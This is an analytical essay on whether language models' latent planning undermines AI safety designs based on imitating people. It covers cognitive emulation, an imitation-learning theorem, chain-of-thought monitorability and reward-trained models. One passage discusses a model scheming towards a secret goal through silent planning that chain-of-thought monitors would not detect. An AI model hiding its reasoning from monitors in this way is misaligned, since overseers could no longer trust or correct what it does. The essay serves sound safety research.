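# Do language models plan too far ahead for imitation to keep them safe?

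## Planning horizons and designs that rely on imitating people

A language model's planning horizon is how far beyond the next word its internal computation has already determined what it will write. People also have planning horizons, since speakers prepare words before they say them. The horizon matters to AI safety because some proposals for safer systems rely on imitating people. If a system acts or reasons as a person would, its abilities should stay near human ones and people should be able to follow its thinking. How far that holds depends partly on what the model computes between one word and the next.

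### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text. The network then runs again. Each run is a single step, called a forward pass, and yields one token. The network does a fixed amount of processing for each token, as *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) points out, so a comma gets as much as the last digit of a hard multiplication.

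Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each layer, every token in the text has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that people cannot read directly. Each layer has two main operations. Attention moves information between tokens, and the other operation then processes the information at each token separately. After the last layer, a final calculation turns the newest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

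The network computes h(t, ℓ), the hidden state of token t after layer ℓ, only from h(t, ℓ−1) and the states h(s, ℓ−1) of the earlier tokens s < t. So information travels from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, but never from higher layers back to lower ones. The one exception, which Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) stress in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, is that a result from the upper layers can re-enter at the bottom if the model writes it out as a token and then reads that token in.

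Language models can plan because information passes from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose that by layer 20 at token 50, the network has chosen a word to end the sentence with. At token 55, it can use that choice from layer 21 onwards, even if a reader couldn't infer it from the four tokens in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found an example of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Candidates for a rhyme were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the line that would end in the rhyme.

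Training a model to predict the next token can also teach it to prepare for later ones, as Wu and colleagues explain. Training adds up the prediction errors at all positions in a text and adjusts one shared set of weights to reduce the sum. The error at token 55 depends partly on hidden states from token 50, so training also pushes the computation at token 50 towards whatever will help five tokens later, even if it does nothing for token 51. They call this pre-caching. Their rival explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that the features most useful for the present token happen to be useful later too, so the network helps later predictions without devoting any computation to them. To distinguish the two, they trained models without the push from later errors and measured how much worse those models did. The models did much worse on an artificial task that rewards early computation. On ordinary text,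 models that are small by present standards did only slightly worse, though the gap grew with model size.

### Latent planning

In the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", the next token is an article, and the right article depends on the word after it. English uses "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, regardless of spelling ("an hour", "a university"). To choose "an" for a good reason rather than by luck, the model must already have "accountant" in its hidden states when it chooses the article. The example comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026). *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that three small models forecast the coming word at this point and use its first sound to choose the article.

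Latent planning is planning of this kind, carried out in hidden states with no plan written down. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for it:

- Forward planning: a hidden representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, with at least one other token in between.
- Backward planning: the same representation also shapes the words before the planned one, so that the planned word fits.

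In the example, the representation of "accountant" has to bring about both "accountant" and the "an" in front of it.

The second condition is harder to meet, as an example from Hanna and Ameisen shows. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This is forward planning, but the word in between is "is", which anyone could predict without knowing the capital of Texas. Unless the "Austin" representation helps to produce "is", the model has the answer early but doesn't use it to choose the word that leads up to it.

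Other researchers define planning a little differently. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call creating the representation forward planning and using it to choose the intermediate words backward planning. They treat whether those words then make the planned word more likely as a separate test of success. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), planning should also affect the tokens in between. These definitions matter when results seem to conflict, because a study that counts forward planning alone will find more planning than one that asks for both.

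Evidence comes from two kinds of tool. The first is a probe, a small model trained to read a piece of information out of hidden states. If a probe can recover "accountant" from the hidden state at "is", the information is there, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model isn't planning. A probe can also compute part of the answer itself. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists this as a possible explanation when a hidden state appears to contain valid alternative futures, because the decoder may have learned to reconstruct them. Another possibility it lists is that the state only encodes the layout of the environment, from which the futures follow.

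Causal interventions provide stronger evidence than probes. Researchers delete, strengthen or replace a representation in a hidden state and observe whether the output changes. If deleting the representation of "accountant" makes "an" less likely, that representation influenced the choice of article. Claims about planning need this sort of evidence, and I would give a probe result no more weight than its baseline allows.

 

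Researchers can use such tools to study how far ahead a model plans. The horizon extends one word past the article in the "accountant" sentence and covers a line in Haiku's couplet. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared tasks by measuring how much information the prompt's hidden states shared with those behind each later token. The shared information faded within a few tokens on strings from a formal grammar, but held steady or rose on path-finding problems. A figure for a model's planning horizon therefore means little unless the task and the method of measurement are stated.

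### Three things called planning ahead

When people say that a language model plans ahead, they may mean that it prepares later words, works out an answer silently, or pursues a goal over a long task.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it wrote "Austin". They found an intermediate representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with one of California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The model made the inference from Dallas to Texas to Austin within a single step, alongside a more direct association. Because "Austin" is the very next token, a model that planned only one token ahead could still do this, and someone reading its text would see none of the reasoning.

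The visible counterpart is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Korbak and colleagues describe it as working memory. The model writes down an intermediate result, takes that text in as input at the bottom layer, and can then use all its layers to continue the reasoning.

Pursuing a goal over a long task is a different ability again. A model that works for hours on a piece of software may keep to one aim by writing down a plan and rereading it, with hardly any preparation of later words at each token. A model that writes a couplet may prepare a rhyme a full line ahead and have no aim beyond the couplet. These abilities are linked because planning silently could help a model hide its goal. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model with strong latent planning could scheme, that is, work towards a secret goal, without alerting monitors that read its chain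 of thought. The planning horizon and the amount of silent work are relevant to that worry, but neither measures how long a model can hold on to a goal. The abilities at issue here are preparing later words and working out answers silently.

### Three arguments from imitation and readable text

An imitation-bounded design is a system that is claimed to be safe because it does, or thinks, only what a human would. This limit is also its commercial weakness. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) states that there is no reason to believe a model trained by pure imitation would be more capable than the people it imitates.

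The output-imitation argument holds that a system is safe if its outputs are distributed like a human's. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend this by arguing that a system that seized control of humanity and let it die out would be a very poor imitation of any person. The process-imitation argument holds that a system is safe if it reaches its outputs by humanlike reasoning. In *Cognitive Emulation*, the AI company Conjecture proposes systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The visible-reasoning argument holds that people can oversee a system because long reasoning has to pass through text they can read. Korbak and colleagues make this argument with many caveats.

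Strictly, only the output-imitation and process-imitation arguments describe imitation-bounded designs, since a model with a readable chain of thought may be far more capable than any person. The visible-reasoning argument still relies partly on imitation. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) attribute the readability of chains of thought to training on human text, which gives the tokens roughly the meanings that people would give them.

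Each argument makes a different assumption about what happens inside a step. Output imitation allows any mechanism. A model could decide a whole chapter at its first word and still pass, provided that a person might have written that chapter and that the likeness held in situations where it mattered. Critics focus on these conditions. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation Learning Considered Unsafe?*, observes that people make decisions by planning, so a competent imitator should be expected to learn something like that planning process. The imitator would then contain a planner, and matching past outputs would not establish the planner's goal.

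Process imitation depends on what happens inside each step. Conjecture does not require artificial neurons to work like real ones, but it does require the system's reasoning to follow human reasoning at some level of description, with no unexplained processing beneath that level. If a model prepared its sentences in a way no human speaker does, that would be evidence against the claim that it reasons like a person, even if every sentence looked human. It is less clear how strong that evidence would be, since a system that finds rhymes differently from people might still make decisions as they do.

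The visible-reasoning argument depends on a limit to how much serial computation a model can do between one readable token and the next. Researchers now call this limit opaque serial depth, a term from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). In a standard transformer, it grows with the number of layers. It is separate from how many words ahead the model plans. Information can pass from token to token without returning to lower layers, so a network can carry a plan across fifty tokens without gaining extra layers in which to reason about it.

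Do these arguments still hold if models plan further ahead than people do when they speak, or plan in a different way? And could a humanlike planning horizon serve as a safety standard that developers could measure and be held to?

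## The view that imitating people keeps a system within human limits

People are the only general intelligences that anyone has long experience managing. Laws, audits and job contracts are designed for people, who work at human speed and can rarely do great harm before somebody notices. Supporters of imitation argue that a system that stays close to people also stays within what these institutions can handle. The company Conjecture applies this argument to a system's reasoning. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) apply it to outputs in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* and prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner's actions can stay close to a person's.

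### Cognitive emulation

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in 2022, and the company published its proposal in February 2023. In it, Conjecture first criticizes how developers give AI new abilities. They train a network with more computing power, and the network develops internal algorithms that nobody designed or understands. Conjecture calls such computation "Magic". Users kept finding new abilities in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, long after its release. If abilities appear this way, a developer can't tell when a system that has always seemed harmless becomes dangerous.

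Conjecture therefore aims for a system whose abilities people can predict and bound, which is a more modest goal than a system that shares human values and needs no supervision. Comparing two players helps explain its slogan about being good at chess for human reasons. A strong human player recognises patterns, considers a handful of moves and follows a few of them some way ahead. A program that examines millions of positions a second might win as often, but knowing how people play would not help anyone guess which positions it misjudges, or how much better it would get on a faster computer. If the program played well for human reasons, an observer could expect it to have human limits and make human mistakes.

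Conjecture has in mind a logical emulation rather than a physical one, so it could run on a neural network or a conventional program. The description of the human reasoning must not "leak", Conjecture's word for having unexplained processing beneath it. For example, a component might check invoices as a bookkeeper would, by reading each invoice, comparing it with the order and flagging any mismatch. If the component had also learned to guess which suppliers are honest from their writing style, and this affected what it flagged, the description would leak, even if every flag were correct.

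Conjecture accepts that useful systems will need some Magic, but it wants developers to use as little as possible and to record where it is. Its model is Rust, a programming language that rules out unsafe memory access by default. A programmer who needs such access has to mark that code with the keyword "unsafe", so reviewers know where the guarantees stop. Conjecture also wants people to be able to understand the finished system, which distinguishes its proposal from uploading, the idea of copying a particular person's brain into a computer. People might trust an upload because they trusted the copying process, but the copy would still be a black box.

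The proposal includes what Conjecture calls a good litmus test for whether a developer has really built an emulation. If emulations replaced the people in any scheme that relies on people, such as a rule that two pharmacists must check each prescription, the scheme should go on working without any drastic change in behaviour. This test concerns only behaviour, so a system that matched a pharmacist's decisions by thoroughly alien means could pass it. The proposal's ban on leaks is the part that constrains how the system reaches its decisions.

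Conjecture expects that developers can largely leave emotions, values and desires out of an emulation while keeping its ability to work on any task it is given. This fits badly with its claim that laws and social institutions assume agents with certain limits, including emotional and self-preservational ones. The threat of prison, for example, restrains people because they don't want to go there. An emulation without such feelings would reason like a person but lack one of the things that make people manageable, so its developers would have to restrain it some other way.

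### What findings about language models say about it

Conjecture does not claim that today's language models are emulations of people. The February post excludes end-to-end systems, in which a single training process shapes everything from input to output, and gives a future GPT-5 as an example of what Conjecture doesn't want. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published in July, goes further, stating that large language models use logic "entirely different from how humans think". If researchers found that such a model plans its sentences in a way no speaker does, Conjecture could count the finding in its favour. It would be a reason not to build an emulation out of that model, but not evidence against the proposal itself.

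The July document still gives language models a role, in systems that developers assemble from components "using LLMs sparingly", with each model trained for a specific and predictable task. A person stays in the loop, and the system shows its work in language that users can read and edit. Every language model inside such a system is Magic and is marked as such. Its planning horizon matters in a limited way, because the developer has to show that whatever the model prepares in its hidden states can't affect more than its assigned task. A component that drafts one sentence from a fixed outline could plan to the end of that sentence without causing problems, but one that writes the outline has much more room to make decisions that no other part of the system records.

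The proposal does not require a humanlike planning horizon. The ban on leaks could imply one, but only if the developer's description of human reasoning included how speakers prepare words. Conjecture leaves the level of description open. An emulation of how an engineer chooses between two designs might reasonably treat sentence production as an implementation detail, as it does neurons.

### Is the human range safe?

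Conjecture's case relies on the claim that people have plenty of experience building systems that are broadly beneficial and safe while operating at human levels of ability. The computer scientist Wei Dai disputed this in a comment on Conjecture's post. He argued that people do not know how to do this, since they can't build a corporation or an economy whose most powerful leaders refrain from racing to develop dangerous AI. Even organisations devoted to AI safety, he wrote, race for new abilities and hand them to larger companies. He added that Conjecture had itself provided an example by withholding technical details because most other developers were racing.

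A reader replied that people manage it to some extent, since food companies do not routinely and knowingly poison their customers and medicine does more good than harm, unlike in Victorian times. But the reader doubted that this helped much. Conjecture gives a better answer in its footnotes, because it makes a weaker claim there. It says human thinking has the advantage of being familiar, so people know roughly where it works acceptably, or at least where the damage stays within tolerable limits. The company denies that people are "inherently aligned" and does not expect human thinking to hold up under extreme conditions.

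I think Dai's objection refutes the stronger claim but not the weaker one, because a range with known disasters in it is easier to prepare for than an unknown range. But people are familiar with human minds at human speed and in human numbers. Another reader of the proposal pointed out that developers could run emulations much faster than human thought, and run many copies together. If a thousand tireless copies of a competent engineer each worked at a hundred times human speed, every step of their reasoning might be human, but as a group they would still be outside anything that existing institutions have dealt with. Imitating the process of human thought limits the kind of thinking a system does, but somebody has to limit the speed and the number of copies separately.

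The top of the human range isn't fixed either. People were poor at arithmetic until they invented positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it with the same brains. Three readers who discussed the proposal together asked a related question. If neuroscientists completely understood a two-year-old's brain, they could list what the child can do now, but could they say what the same brain will do at thirty? Conjecture promises to predict abilities in advance, so it needs an answer to this for any emulation that learns.

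In an interview about the proposal, Leahy conceded that he expected someone could make an emulation superhumanly intelligent just by changing some of its variables, and that its safety case would then fail. The July document likewise claims only that the approach, done well, would turn a risk of misaligned systems into a risk of misused ones. So the operator has to keep the system within human limits. The design would let people check whether the operator had done so, which they cannot do with a large network trained end to end.

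It is also unclear whether anyone can build what Conjecture proposes. Conjecture admits that its approach is slower, and compares the two approaches to two chess programs. Deep Blue, IBM's machine of the 1990s, needed a great deal of specialised human work. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was in some ways simpler and far stronger. Sceptical readers used the same comparison to argue against the proposal, saying that assembling intelligence from parts that people understand resembles what researchers tried for decades before deep learning overtook them.

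Work on cognitive emulation did not get far enough to settle this. By July 2023 Conjecture was presenting it as a way to automate business workflows with libraries of "AI macros". In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Neither of the company's two documents reports running the swap test on a working system. Cognitive emulation therefore remains a specification, and Conjecture's closure is weak evidence about whether it can be met, since companies close for many reasons.

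### A theorem about imitating outputs

The other version of the view needs no theory of human thinking. Cohen and colleagues consider a learner that acts in the world and can ask a person, the demonstrator, to act in its place. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the world restarts after each attempt. This learner gets no restarts and no separate practice period, so it has to avoid serious mistakes while it is still learning whom it is imitating.

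Suppose a shop wants software to handle complaints as its best clerk would. The software starts with a list of models of the clerk. Each model has a starting weight and gives the probability of every action after every possible history. Whenever the clerk decides a case, the software uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of the models that predicted the decision well. It then shortlists every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all others with equal or greater weight. A smaller α gives a longer shortlist and a more cautious learner.

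The software then deliberately underestimates the probability of each action by using the lowest value that any shortlisted model assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the software asks the clerk with the remaining probability. The table uses invented numbers and a shortlist of two models, the first of which describes the clerk correctly.

| Action | Model A (correct) | Model B | Software acts alone | Total, including cases passed to the clerk |
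|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Refuse | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Call the manager | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Ask the clerk | | | 0.20 | |

No action in the last column is more than 1.2 times as likely as it would be if the clerk worked alone. A similar limit holds whenever the correct model is on the shortlist. The minimum for an action then can't exceed the clerk's own probability of taking it, and asking adds at most that probability multiplied by θ, the chance of asking. Every action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times as likely as it would be under the clerk alone, and an action the clerk would never take has probability zero.

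Always asking would satisfy this trivially, so the theory also has to show that the questions become rare. Write |A| for the number of available actions and w for the starting weight of the correct model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Because this is finite, the chance of asking has to shrink, although the software may never stop asking altogether. They also prove that the correct model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Their main theorem combines these results. Let B be any bad event within the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the clerk had acted throughout. The probability that B happens under the software, while the correct model stays on the shortlist, is at most

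X / [ln Y − 3 ln ln(1 + Y^(1/3))]³,

where X = t² × |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12) and Y = X/(27p). As p falls towards zero, so does the bound. In words, if something would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge.

In a simulation, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, choosing four yes-or-no features each time, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly fail to follow the pattern that client wants. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run and lost no clients. That is 1.5% of all steps, or about 4% of the roughly 12,300 occasions per run when a client needed something (author's own arithmetic).

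The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The list of models has to contain an exactly correct model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues call this infeasible in many real settings and hope that an approximately correct model would do.
- Someone has to choose α well below w. That requires an estimate of w, for which they can offer no general guidance.
- The world and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it.

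Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is very loose. With favourable values (two actions, a starting weight of one half on the correct model, α of 0.005 and an event that takes a single step), it drops below 1, and so excludes anything, only when the person's own probability is below about 1 in 10^428 (author's own arithmetic). The (1 + θ) rule is far more informative for a single step. The correct model also has a chance of up to α/w, or 1% with these values, of dropping off the shortlist, in which case the theorem no longer applies. Reducing α tenfold reduces this chance tenfold but makes the bound on questions a thousand times larger.

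I read the result as a proof that cautious imitation is possible in principle, but I wouldn't use it to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The language models companies now deploy draw each token from one set of probabilities. They don't keep a shortlist of theories about the person they imitate, or hand a decision to that person when the theories disagree. Cohen and Hutter's later argument that imitation is safe therefore has to rely on good prediction to provide most of the protection that asking the person provides here.

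The theorem has no term for the planning horizon. A model of the clerk is a rule that maps histories to probabilities, and the proof does not depend on how a system computes the rule.

### How close is close enough?

For text, a simpler calculation shows what a match in outputs guarantees. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

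where the sum runs over all possible texts x. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The divergence for a whole text equals the sum of the average divergences at each token. Pinsker's inequality then limits how far the two can disagree about any event: the difference in probability is at most √(D/2).

Suppose that, whatever the text so far, an imitator and a person differ by at most 0.000001 nats on the next token. Over 1,000 tokens, the total difference is at most 0.001 nats. The square root of half that total is about 0.022, so the probability of any event differs between them by at most about 2.2 percentage points. (The figures here and in the next two paragraphs are the author's own arithmetic.) The event can be anything that depends on the text, such as "the text contains a working exploit" or "the text persuades its reader to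 send money". The calculation again contains no term for the planning horizon, so the guarantee is the same for any imitator that meets the condition, whether it plans one word ahead or five hundred.

The guarantee weakens as texts get longer. At 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, the total divergence may reach 0.1 nats and the limit is 22 percentage points. At two million tokens, which an AI agent could write over days of work on a large project, the limit is 100 points and excludes nothing. The learner that Cohen and colleagues describe, which keeps asking and learning, does better. Their bound on its total divergence grows only as t^(2/3), so the average per step falls towards zero.

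Rare disasters are harder to rule out, because a margin of 2.2 percentage points is huge compared with a one-in-a-billion chance. The limit on such events depends on the direction of the divergence. Ordinary training on human text reduces D(human‖model), which averages over what people write. If that divergence is 0.001 nats, the model could still produce a one-in-a-billion event about once in 1,000 texts. Cohen and colleagues instead bound D(model‖human), which averages over what the imitator does. At 0.001 nats, this bound limits the same event to about once in 10,000 texts and completely excludes anything a person would never do. A model can therefore score very well at predicting people and still occasionally do something that hardly anyone would. These figures all assume that the match continues to hold in new situations, which a good match in training does not establish.

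### A ceiling on ability

*Conditioning Predictive Models* addresses limits on what a system can do, rather than on how often it does harm. It compares imitation with a similar approach, predicting what the world's text would contain, and favours prediction because nothing suggests that a pure imitator would surpass the people it imitates. Users could ask a predictive model about people in circumstances that have never existed, for example by describing a researcher starting a project and requesting the report from a year later. The model could produce work that nobody in its training data could have done, because it might predict that more capable people would exist under the stated conditions.

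This raises the limit a long way but doesn't remove it. The paper sets the limit at whatever a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years, and calls this the "max human" level. A system that delivered five years of an expert team's work on request would be within this limit, even though no single person could keep up with it. Anyone who claims that imitation keeps a system human-level therefore needs to specify which humans, how many, and how long they have.

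The claim about pure imitation is also weaker than a proof, since it amounts to the absence of an argument. It applies only to systems trained entirely by imitation. Developers usually then train language models by reinforcement, rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats it as an open question whether the resulting model still predicts people or has become an agent that pursues reward. If it has become such an agent, the argument that imitation keeps it within human limits no longer applies.

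The paper also describes its safe predictor as "myopic", meaning that it makes each output the best available prediction and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. A myopic predictor can still plan ahead. A model that writes "an" because it has already planned to write "accountant" is making the best prediction of the next word, since a person about to write "accountant" would write "an" too. A model would break the rule if it steered the sentence towards "accountant" because that ending was easy to predict. It might have the same planning horizon as the first model, but it would be shaping the text for a purpose that the imitated person doesn't have.

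A system that stays at a human level may still work differently from people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that any competent predictor will probably need something like planning to manage its own computation, because it can't simulate the whole world and has to choose what to work out in detail. A similar difference can arise when a model reasons in writing. People divide tasks into steps that suit them, and a model with different strengths may do worse if it has to follow the same steps. This gives developers an incentive to let the model find its own steps.

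## The view that training on human text does not produce human thinking

A model may also come to reason differently from people without any developer encouraging it, because predicting a text is a different task from writing one. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, makes this argument about OpenAI's GPT language models. He argues that a system trained on human text can learn abilities its human writers lack, in response to people who believed it couldn't. He adds that it would be surprising if such a system came to think as people do.

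### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. Suppose one line is "2021, 43, 47". The writer picked 43 and 47 and multiplied them, but a model reads from left to right, so it has to factor 2021 to predict 43. If the primes have 300 digits each, any laptop can multiply them instantly, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product within a lifetime.

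Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If the model can predict only that a two-digit prime is coming, it can spread its probability evenly over all 21, for a penalty of ln 21, or about 3.0 nats. If the list always puts the smaller prime factor of 2021 first, that prime must lie between 2021/97, about 21, and the square root of 2021, about 45. Only six primes fall in that range, so a model that uses this shortcut can cut the penalty to ln 6, about 1.8 nats. To reach zero, it must factor the number or have memorised the line (author's own arithmetic). Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement well beyond the skill the writer needed.

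Predicting ordinary text can be a different task from writing it. A journalist reports what happened yesterday, but a model that predicts the article has to forecast those events. A songwriter may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict with one pass through its layers per token. People make slips without trying, but to predict a slip the model needs to know a good deal about the person. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who works out which mistakes her character would make and performs them, without having to be as error-prone herself.

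A commenter on the post objected that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to play like a human and lose badly to the chess program Stockfish. Another commenter replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If game records name the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor given "White wins" has to predict winning moves for White, and a user could get superhuman play by typing those words. The second commenter admitted that real training may never produce a predictor that good.

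The actress comparison also shows that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't directly challenge the output-imitation argument, since a perfect predictor of human text would write text distributed exactly like human text. His argument does challenge the claims that imitation limits ability and that it copies human reasoning.

Language models were already better than people at predicting the next token by 2022. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked 60 people to guess the next token of web pages, and the guesses were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a model with about a thousandth as many parameters (the weights that training adjusts) beat every participant. Seven people who practised for around five hours each still scored about average. Some of the gap may arise because people aren't used to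 how models divide up text, since it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better because they have stored more general knowledge, and that they may still plan poorly.

Reading speed provides better evidence of a difference in process. People read predictable words faster, so their reading times indicate what they expected. Oh and Linzen (2025) explain in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that better language models matched reading times more closely until about 2022, but since then better models have matched them less closely. They attribute the reversal to memory. An English-speaking child meets at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3's training data contained as many as 15 trillion. Models also keep every earlier word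 of a text available. Readers stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, but models predict only mild difficulty, possibly because they can consider several structures at once. When researchers let a model see only the last few words, its predictions match human reading times better.

According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), the reversal appears with both larger models and more training data, so it doesn't seem to depend on how a model became better at prediction. This fits Yudkowsky's view that training pulls a model past human performance. But reading times measure what readers expect, so they provide little evidence about how writers choose their words or how far ahead they plan.

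### What a limited network learns

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that what training rewards is very weak evidence about what a network will learn. Some people would love to predict the lottery, but you can't infer much about their minds from that. A network has limited computation, and training directs that computation to wherever it reduces the penalty most. Lists of primes are rare, so a network might well learn only the shortcut, leaving the remaining penalty of 1.8 nats.

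Kulveit also thinks that limited computation can push a model towards human thinking. The most efficient way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the process that caused it. If a pupil always forgets to carry the one, a model can predict the pupil's answers by doing the same sums with the same mistake. Kulveit expects that in other cases the most efficient method will be nothing like the human one.

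Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, agreed with Yudkowsky that predictors would eventually become much smarter than people and think very differently from them. He doubted that we can infer much from this about the systems we will meet first. Suppose you play rock paper scissors and can see your opponent's move in advance, but only in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem, but a program that wins a third of its games has not learned to break it.

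Christiano proposed the more useful question of whether a model gets its most useful abilities by copying human steps. You could ask a model to forecast a news event directly, then to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the event step by step. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from following human reasoning. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways.

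These replies don't refute Yudkowsky's main point, because nothing in the training task stops improvement at the human level. But they defeat his inference that a harder task leads to alien thinking. Brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next, as Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out, and that fact alone doesn't show how people reason.

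### The same text from different processes

A model's outputs don't always show how it produced them. Suppose one model has memorised every line of the lists of prime factors in its training data, while another has learned to factor. Both predict 43 after 2021, and no test on those lists can tell them apart. A test on a product that neither has seen can, because the first model can only guess.

Networks trained on the same data can perform alike on familiar examples and differently on new ones. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same architecture and training data, and they scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar examples. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither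 sentence implies the other, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A copy that relied on shared words would get every such pair wrong, yet its score on familiar examples would be close to the others'.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports a milder version of this. On most familiar tests, pairs of models gave the same answer over 90% of the time, and sharing the same random start to their main training changed agreement by only one or two points. On one set of unusual examples, agreement was 88% for pairs that shared a start and 82% for pairs that did not. These models are small and old, and chance may matter less with larger training sets. But *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) also found training runs that behaved inconsistently on unfamiliar data, and linked this to the training data and to a bias towards simple rules.

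*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It accepts that training generally determines a model's behaviour but not how the network produces it. In four settings, however, it found that models with equivalent behaviour can share a compact common mechanism. If that holds widely, separately trained models may resemble one another more than their weights suggest, though they could all still differ from people.

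For the output-imitation argument, this means a close match on training text guarantees little about other situations. A developer who wants to rely on the match in new situations needs a reason to think the process that produced it will keep producing it there. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a method for estimating whether two networks share a mechanism without first working out what it is. But the method compares networks with each other, and no one can read a human writer's hidden states as they can a network's.

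### How planning can separate two matching systems

Systems with matching outputs can differ in how they plan. Suppose two models write replies to customers who want refunds, and both closely match a good clerk's letters. One model decides whether to refund only when it reaches the last paragraph. The other decides at the first word and chooses which facts to mention to lead up to that decision. In the training letters, the clerk knew all the facts before starting, so the two models reach the same decisions and write the same letters.

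The company then connects both models to its delivery database, and halfway through a letter a record arrives showing that the parcel never reached the customer. The model that decides late can use the record. The model that decides early may keep arguing for a refusal, because its hidden states still carry that decision, or it may change its decision. We can't tell which from the training letters, because nothing like this happened in them.

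Planning far ahead isn't a fault in itself. The clerk probably also decided before writing, and a model that planned less than the clerk might promise a refund in its first sentence and then find no grounds for one. The danger comes from a difference between the model and the clerk that the old letters don't show. Making the model plan only as far ahead as the clerk wouldn't remove that danger, since it could decide at the same point for different reasons. Developers would learn more by changing the facts halfway through many letters and comparing the model's response with what clerks do than by measuring only how far ahead the model plans.

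### Reinforcement learning after imitation

The argument so far concerns models that only predict text, and few deployed systems are like that. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described all leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners that start from a purely predictive "base" model. A reader who reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said that, by 2024, the question of what a model trained only to predict human text could do no longer mattered much in practice.

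Reinforcement may also make a model plan further ahead. Suppose 70% of writers would continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" and the rest with "a bookkeeper". Training would heavily penalise a pure predictor that had settled on "accountant" whenever the next word was "a". The predictor does best to prepare both nouns in those proportions and let the random choice of article decide between them. If raters always reward "accountant", training no longer penalises the model for settling on it early. This reasoning doesn't show that reinforcement actually lengthens the planning horizon, only that it could.

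To keep a reward-trained model from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty for its distance from the base model. The model then maximises

expected reward − β × D(model‖base),

where D is the KL divergence and a larger β means a tighter leash. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows, the best solution multiplies the base model's probability for each text by exp(reward/β) and then rescales so that everything adds up to 1. If the base model would do something once in 22,000 texts, and this earns 10β more reward than anything else, the trained model will do it about half the time (author's own arithmetic).

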